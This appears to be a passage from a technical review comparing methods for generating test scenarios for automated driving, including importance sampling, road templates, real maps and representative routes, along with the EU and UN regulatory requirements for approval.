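The simulated traffic tends to be more uniform than the recorded traffic. One of the two available simulators, OpenTrafficSim, cannot make a vehicle use the oncoming lane to pass a parked car, so the converter leaves out parked cars, a common difficulty on narrow city streets.

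Scenario Factory does not change the road. In the Garching example, the simulated traffic and the optimisation left all curves and lane widths as they were, so the pipeline would have found the critical radius of the Aachen prototype only if a suitable curve happened to lie within 400 m. However, random mode needs only a road network, so engineers could give it generated maps and add traffic to each one, whereas none of the Aachen driving tests included traffic.

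The pipeline also includes a program that steers the surrounding vehicles until the car under test fails. Like a search over road shapes, the program finds failures but does not show how likely they are.

### Recorded driving and importance sampling

Recordings of real traffic show how often different situations occur. Klischat expects recorded data to provide insight into probabilities, but notes that collecting and processing large amounts of it is expensive. Finkeldei and colleagues add that scenarios taken from recordings can be no more varied than the recordings themselves.

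A tester who draws scenarios as often as they occur in the recordings can estimate a failure rate directly. But a good driving function rarely fails, so nearly all runs end without incident. Jesenski (2026), in *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, addresses this with importance sampling. The tester runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in the recordings, then weights each run to correct for the difference.

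Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, and the driving function fails in 5% of the tight ones and never in the others. Its true failure rate is then 5 per 100,000 cut-ins. If a tester draws 10,000 cut-ins at their natural frequency, about ten are tight, and there is a 61% chance that none of the runs fails. With importance sampling, the tester makes half of the runs tight.

| | Tight cut-ins | Ordinary cut-ins |
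|---|---|---|
| Share in recorded driving (p) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the test (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run (p/q) | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 250 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs divided by the number of runs:

250 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000

The standard error is about 6% of this value. Reaching the same precision at the natural frequency would take about 5 million runs. At one minute per run, a single computer would need almost ten years instead of a week.

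The estimate can be wrong when the function fails where the tester does not expect it to. Suppose the function also fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, which raises the true rate to 6 per 100,000. The 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 5% chance of containing such a failure, so the estimate usually stays near 5. If one occurs, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to 25. Jesenski filters the weights to keep the results numerically stable, but a filter that removed the heaviest weights would also hide these unexpected failures.

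The estimate also depends on the accuracy of the recorded frequencies. If tight cut-ins actually make up 0.2% of all cut-ins, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

Testers do not know in advance which scenarios are dangerous. Jesenski uses the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, shifts the sampling towards those that proved critical, and repeats. This becomes difficult when a scenario has many parameters, so he shifts the sampling only for groups of parameters that are relevant to the outcome.

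He also needed a statistical model that places vehicles on the road realistically. Earlier models covered simple roads such as straight motorway sections, and he extended them to junctions. His model includes factors such as how long ago the traffic lights changed and how far a vehicle is from the point where its path crosses another. The first version used Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. He later switched to sum-product networks because they handle many parameters better.

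This lets testers estimate failure rates at junctions as well as on motorways. But a traffic model trained on recordings contains no evidence of how people drive at junction angles missing from those recordings.

### Why an even sweep gives no risk figure

A tester who spreads curve radii evenly over a range also over-represents some situations, because real curve radii are not evenly distributed. Unlike in importance sampling, the tester has not applied weights to correct for this.

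In the second Aachen experiment, the radii ran from 50 to 500 m. If the function fails on all left curves below the critical radius of 177 m and only on those, it fails in 28% of evenly spaced runs. If the engineers had extended the range to 1,000 m, the same function would have failed in 13% of runs. The percentage therefore depends on the chosen range as well as on the function.

As with junction angles, engineers have to weight the results by how common each band of radii is on real roads. If 5% of the left curves that cars pass in a hilly region have a radius below 177 m, the function fails on 5% of the left curves there. If the share in a flat region is 0.2%, it fails on 0.2%. Engineers can reuse the same simulated runs for both regions and change only the weights.

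The weights have to reflect how often cars drive each curve, because the number of curves alone can be very misleading. In a district with 100 left curves, ten might be tight and carry 200 cars a day each, while the other 90 are wide and carry 5,000 each. Tight curves would then make up 10% of all curves but only 0.4% of all trips through a curve. A map is enough to calculate the first figure, but the second also requires traffic data.

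Correct weights are not enough if the function fails only under an additional condition. If it fails on a 150 m curve only in the rain or behind a lorry, the engineers also need to know how often these conditions occur on such curves.

### Copying roads from a map

BMW and the simulation equipment supplier dSPACE made the case for real maps in 2022, in slides published by the NDS Association, which develops a standard for map data. They argue that artificial scenarios "will not be able to reflect the complexity of the real world" and that high-definition maps are the key to creating complex scenarios automatically. They also consider it infeasible to simulate complete cities in real time, so testers first have to identify the relevant situations. Real time matters because a test with the car's actual control unit cannot run faster than the unit does.

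Berlin has 19,931 junctions, according to Chan and colleagues. If they are T-junctions and crossroads in the same proportions as on the map tiles that Becker and colleagues analysed, and cars may turn in every direction, they have about 145,000 possible movements. At one minute each, one test rig could drive all of them in about 100 days and 100 rigs could do it in a day, so testing every movement without other traffic is feasible. With 100 variations of traffic and weather for each movement, the 100 rigs would need more than three months, and they would have to start again after every change to the software.

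The claim about complexity has some support. The Xi'an elements lost irregularities of the real roads, and an unusual lane spacing exposed Apollo's failure to change lanes. But eight generated junctions exercised nearly as much of Apollo's planner code as the whole San Francisco map, so much of a real map's complexity is repetition, at least for the planner's code.

Real maps also contain mistakes, such as the impossibly tight turning lanes in the commercial map of Berlin. A failure on such a lane is caused by the map, and an engineer has to check the failure by hand. Whether the mistake matters depends on the test, because a car that uses the same map on the road will encounter the same error.

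A copied road also has only one value for each dimension. If the function fails on a real curve with a radius of 150 m and passes on one of 250 m, the limit could be anywhere in between. The curves may also differ in lane width or slope, so the radius may not be the cause. As with a bend found by a search, an engineer can turn the failing curve into a template to find the cause.

### Virtual routes that represent a region

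Esselborn's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Framework zur skalierbaren Validierung automatisierter Fahrfunktionen anhand virtueller Testfahrten*, describes a program that plans virtual routes through the real road network so that busy roads appear more often than quiet ones. A simulated car then drives these routes in an environment built entirely from digital map data. Esselborn wrote the thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology while working with Porsche.

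He compared several ways of planning the routes. Some choose the next road at every junction, while others pick a start and a destination and calculate the route between them. As a reference he used floating car data, which are position reports from vehicles in everyday traffic. He divided the roads into categories and used a chi-squared test to check whether each category was as common in the routes as in the reference.

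A made-up example shows how the test works. Suppose a sample of 1,000 road sections from everyday traffic has 400 on motorways, 350 on rural roads and 250 in towns. A sample of 1,000 sections from the virtual routes has 460, 330 and 210. If both came from the same distribution, each would be expected to have about 430, 340 and 230. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

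2 × (30²/430 + 10²/340 + 20²/230) = 8.3

For three categories, a value above 6.0 would occur by chance in less than 5% of cases, so the routes fail the test. With the same percentages but samples of only 100 sections, the value would be 0.83 and the routes would pass. Passing is therefore good evidence only if the samples are large. The test also compares only the chosen categories, so two sets of routes with equal shares of rural roads may still have very different curves.

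Esselborn applied the method to a predictive cruise control, which uses map data to adjust the car's speed to the road ahead. The car drove about 290,000 km of virtual routes in Western Europe, which would take a real test car 200 days of non-stop driving at an average of 60 km/h. He measured how much of the time the function was available, how much of it the driver experienced, and how often the driver had to take over, and then compared regions.

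These measures concern the benefit to the driver. Esselborn assumes that the manufacturer has already demonstrated safety, which would take far more than 290,000 km.

An engineer could also use the routes to weight the results of an even sweep of a road template by how often the routes pass curves of each radius. Esselborn uses standard-definition maps, which usually describe the road rather than each lane. The engineer could estimate curve radii from such a map but would need another source for lane widths, which strongly shifted the critical radius in Aachen.

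### Five methods compared

| Method | Finds failures | Gives a failure rate | Shows what remains untested | Main cost | Trust in the roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied road templates | Yes, if the road causes them | Only after weighting | Yes, within the chosen ranges | Writing templates and running many maps | Exact but idealised |
| Varied or searched traffic | Yes, often quickly | No | Only with a separate coverage measure | Low for the traffic itself | Depends on the map |
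| Recorded driving with importance sampling | Yes, if similar situations are in the data | Yes, for the recorded conditions | Gaps between recorded categories | Recording and modelling traffic | Real, but few places |
| Real maps | Yes, including on odd layouts | Only with traffic data | Roads not yet driven | Detailed maps and many similar roads | Real, with map errors |
| Representative routes | Mostly frequent ones | Yes, for frequent events | Roads not yet driven | Long simulated distances | Depends on the map |

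Representative routes and road templates complement each other because templates can supply many examples of roads that are rare on the routes. Suppose a route crosses one junction per kilometre, and 4 in 100,000 junctions have an angle below 45°, as the normal distribution used in Aachen implies. The car would pass about 12 such junctions in 290,000 km, too few to find the angle at which the function starts to fail, particularly if the junctions also differ in size and slope. An even sweep of angles from 35° to 135° would include 100 such junctions in 1,000 maps.

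The opposite holds for traffic. A template with an empty road has no cyclists or cars cutting in, and a tester who wrote ranges for all of them would again have too many combinations to test. Recorded driving limits the combinations to those that people actually produce. Each of the five methods, used alone, would miss a failure that needs both a rare road and rare traffic.

The effort these methods take is hard to compare because it comes at different stages. A template takes an engineer's time at the start, but anyone can then generate another thousand maps from it. Recordings require special equipment, and their cost rises with every new location. Finkeldei and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, and users can freely rearrange the parts of their pipeline.

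### What the EU rules require

Manufacturers must also satisfy an approval authority. The main EU text for fully automated vehicles is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and to automated parking.

The regulation addresses road layout explicitly. On a test track, the vehicle has to stay in its lane "across the speed range and different curvatures" within its limits, in tests of at least five minutes. On public roads, the authority tests the response to different road geometries, with at least these layouts if they belong to the operational design domain:

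- T-junctions with and without traffic lights and with different rights of way
- crossroads with and without traffic lights and with different rights of way
- roundabouts

Each test takes place with no vehicle ahead, with a car ahead, and with a motorcycle or similar vehicle ahead. The list does not specify junction angles or turning radii, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with right-angled junctions alone, although the tests are meant to show that the vehicle adapts to the variety of shapes in its domain.

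Under the rules on test parameters, the authority chooses combinations of values such as speed and lane curvature, and the test cases must provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences". The requirements for passing apply to every safety-relevant combination of parameters that can occur, including radii of curvature and the number of lanes. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle remains under control. A road template that varies several dimensions together could supply this evidence. The regulation's examples don't include lane width, but the Aachen results suggest that testers should vary it too.

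The regulation allows authorities to assess the manufacturer's results by analysing test coverage and setting minimum thresholds for various metrics, but it does not define the metrics or specify the thresholds.

It does give an indicative risk criterion for market introduction, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use other metrics. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a fatal accident, which is more than four years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day. An unweighted sweep over road shapes cannot contribute to such a figure, because the criterion refers to hours of actual operation.

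Simulation can support an approval but cannot replace the physical tests. Manufacturers have to show that their simulation is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with those of physical tests. For generated maps, this would mean building or finding some real roads with the same dimensions and driving both the real and simulated versions.

The regulation also limits acceleration for vehicles whose passengers stand or wear no seat belts. Unless traffic rules or an emergency require otherwise, the combined forward and sideways acceleration may not exceed 2.4 m/s², and jerk may not exceed 5 m/s³. A shuttle bus can therefore take a turn of 15 m radius at no more than 22 km/h, and only if it neither brakes nor accelerates while turning. Testers could use this limit as a reference value instead of the 3 m/s² from the highway standard.

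In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated parking. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year under a special scheme. The European Commission decided to lift this limit for parking systems first.

The new annex is more specific about road shape. The parking function must cope with tight curves and ramps by planning a suitable path, and the vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h. Testers place the smallest object that the function has to detect at several difficult positions, including:

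- behind a curve
- on a downward ramp, within a metre of where the slope becomes constant
- on the flat area just after a ramp
- behind a curve on a ramp

On a ramp, the car's sensors point up or down relative to the road ahead, so an object close to the change in slope may lie outside their view. The flat maps from the Aachen generator cannot reproduce most of these tests. A template for parking garages would need at least the ramp's gradient and the length of the transition as parameters.

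### The UN guidelines and rules

Work at the United Nations has followed a similar approach but specifies fewer roads. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), by the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, summarises the aims of this work and of the EU regulation. Under these aims, scenarios should cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations in the operational design domain, alongside a limited number of essential scenarios. Experience from vehicles already on the road should lead to new ones. An earlier paper, DGITM (2022), sets out the principle that manufacturers should demonstrate the vehicle's behaviour in normal driving, in avoiding accidents and in its fallback strategies. Road layout matters here as part of the domain, and the coverage goal has no set percentage.

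A domain can be fully covered only if it can be described completely. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, identifies no method for describing a domain completely and lists coverage as an open research issue.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement.

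Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force in early December 2026, because countries can still object. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, stresses that the regulation does not set a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties, which include a safety management system, validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

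The rules are also neutral about intended use, as Siddartha Khastgir explains in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A robotaxi and a motorway lorry use different roads, so the manufacturer's description of the operational design domain determines which layouts matter. In January 2026, the group drafting the rules had a paper on an annex for identifying scenarios from this domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

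Much of the practical detail is still being worked out. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide. A revision is due at a meeting in September 2026. The working group has also asked for a mandate to draft amendments to both texts. Countries may add their own requirements. At the January meeting, the Chinese representative said China's national regulation would build on the global draft but include more detailed provisions.
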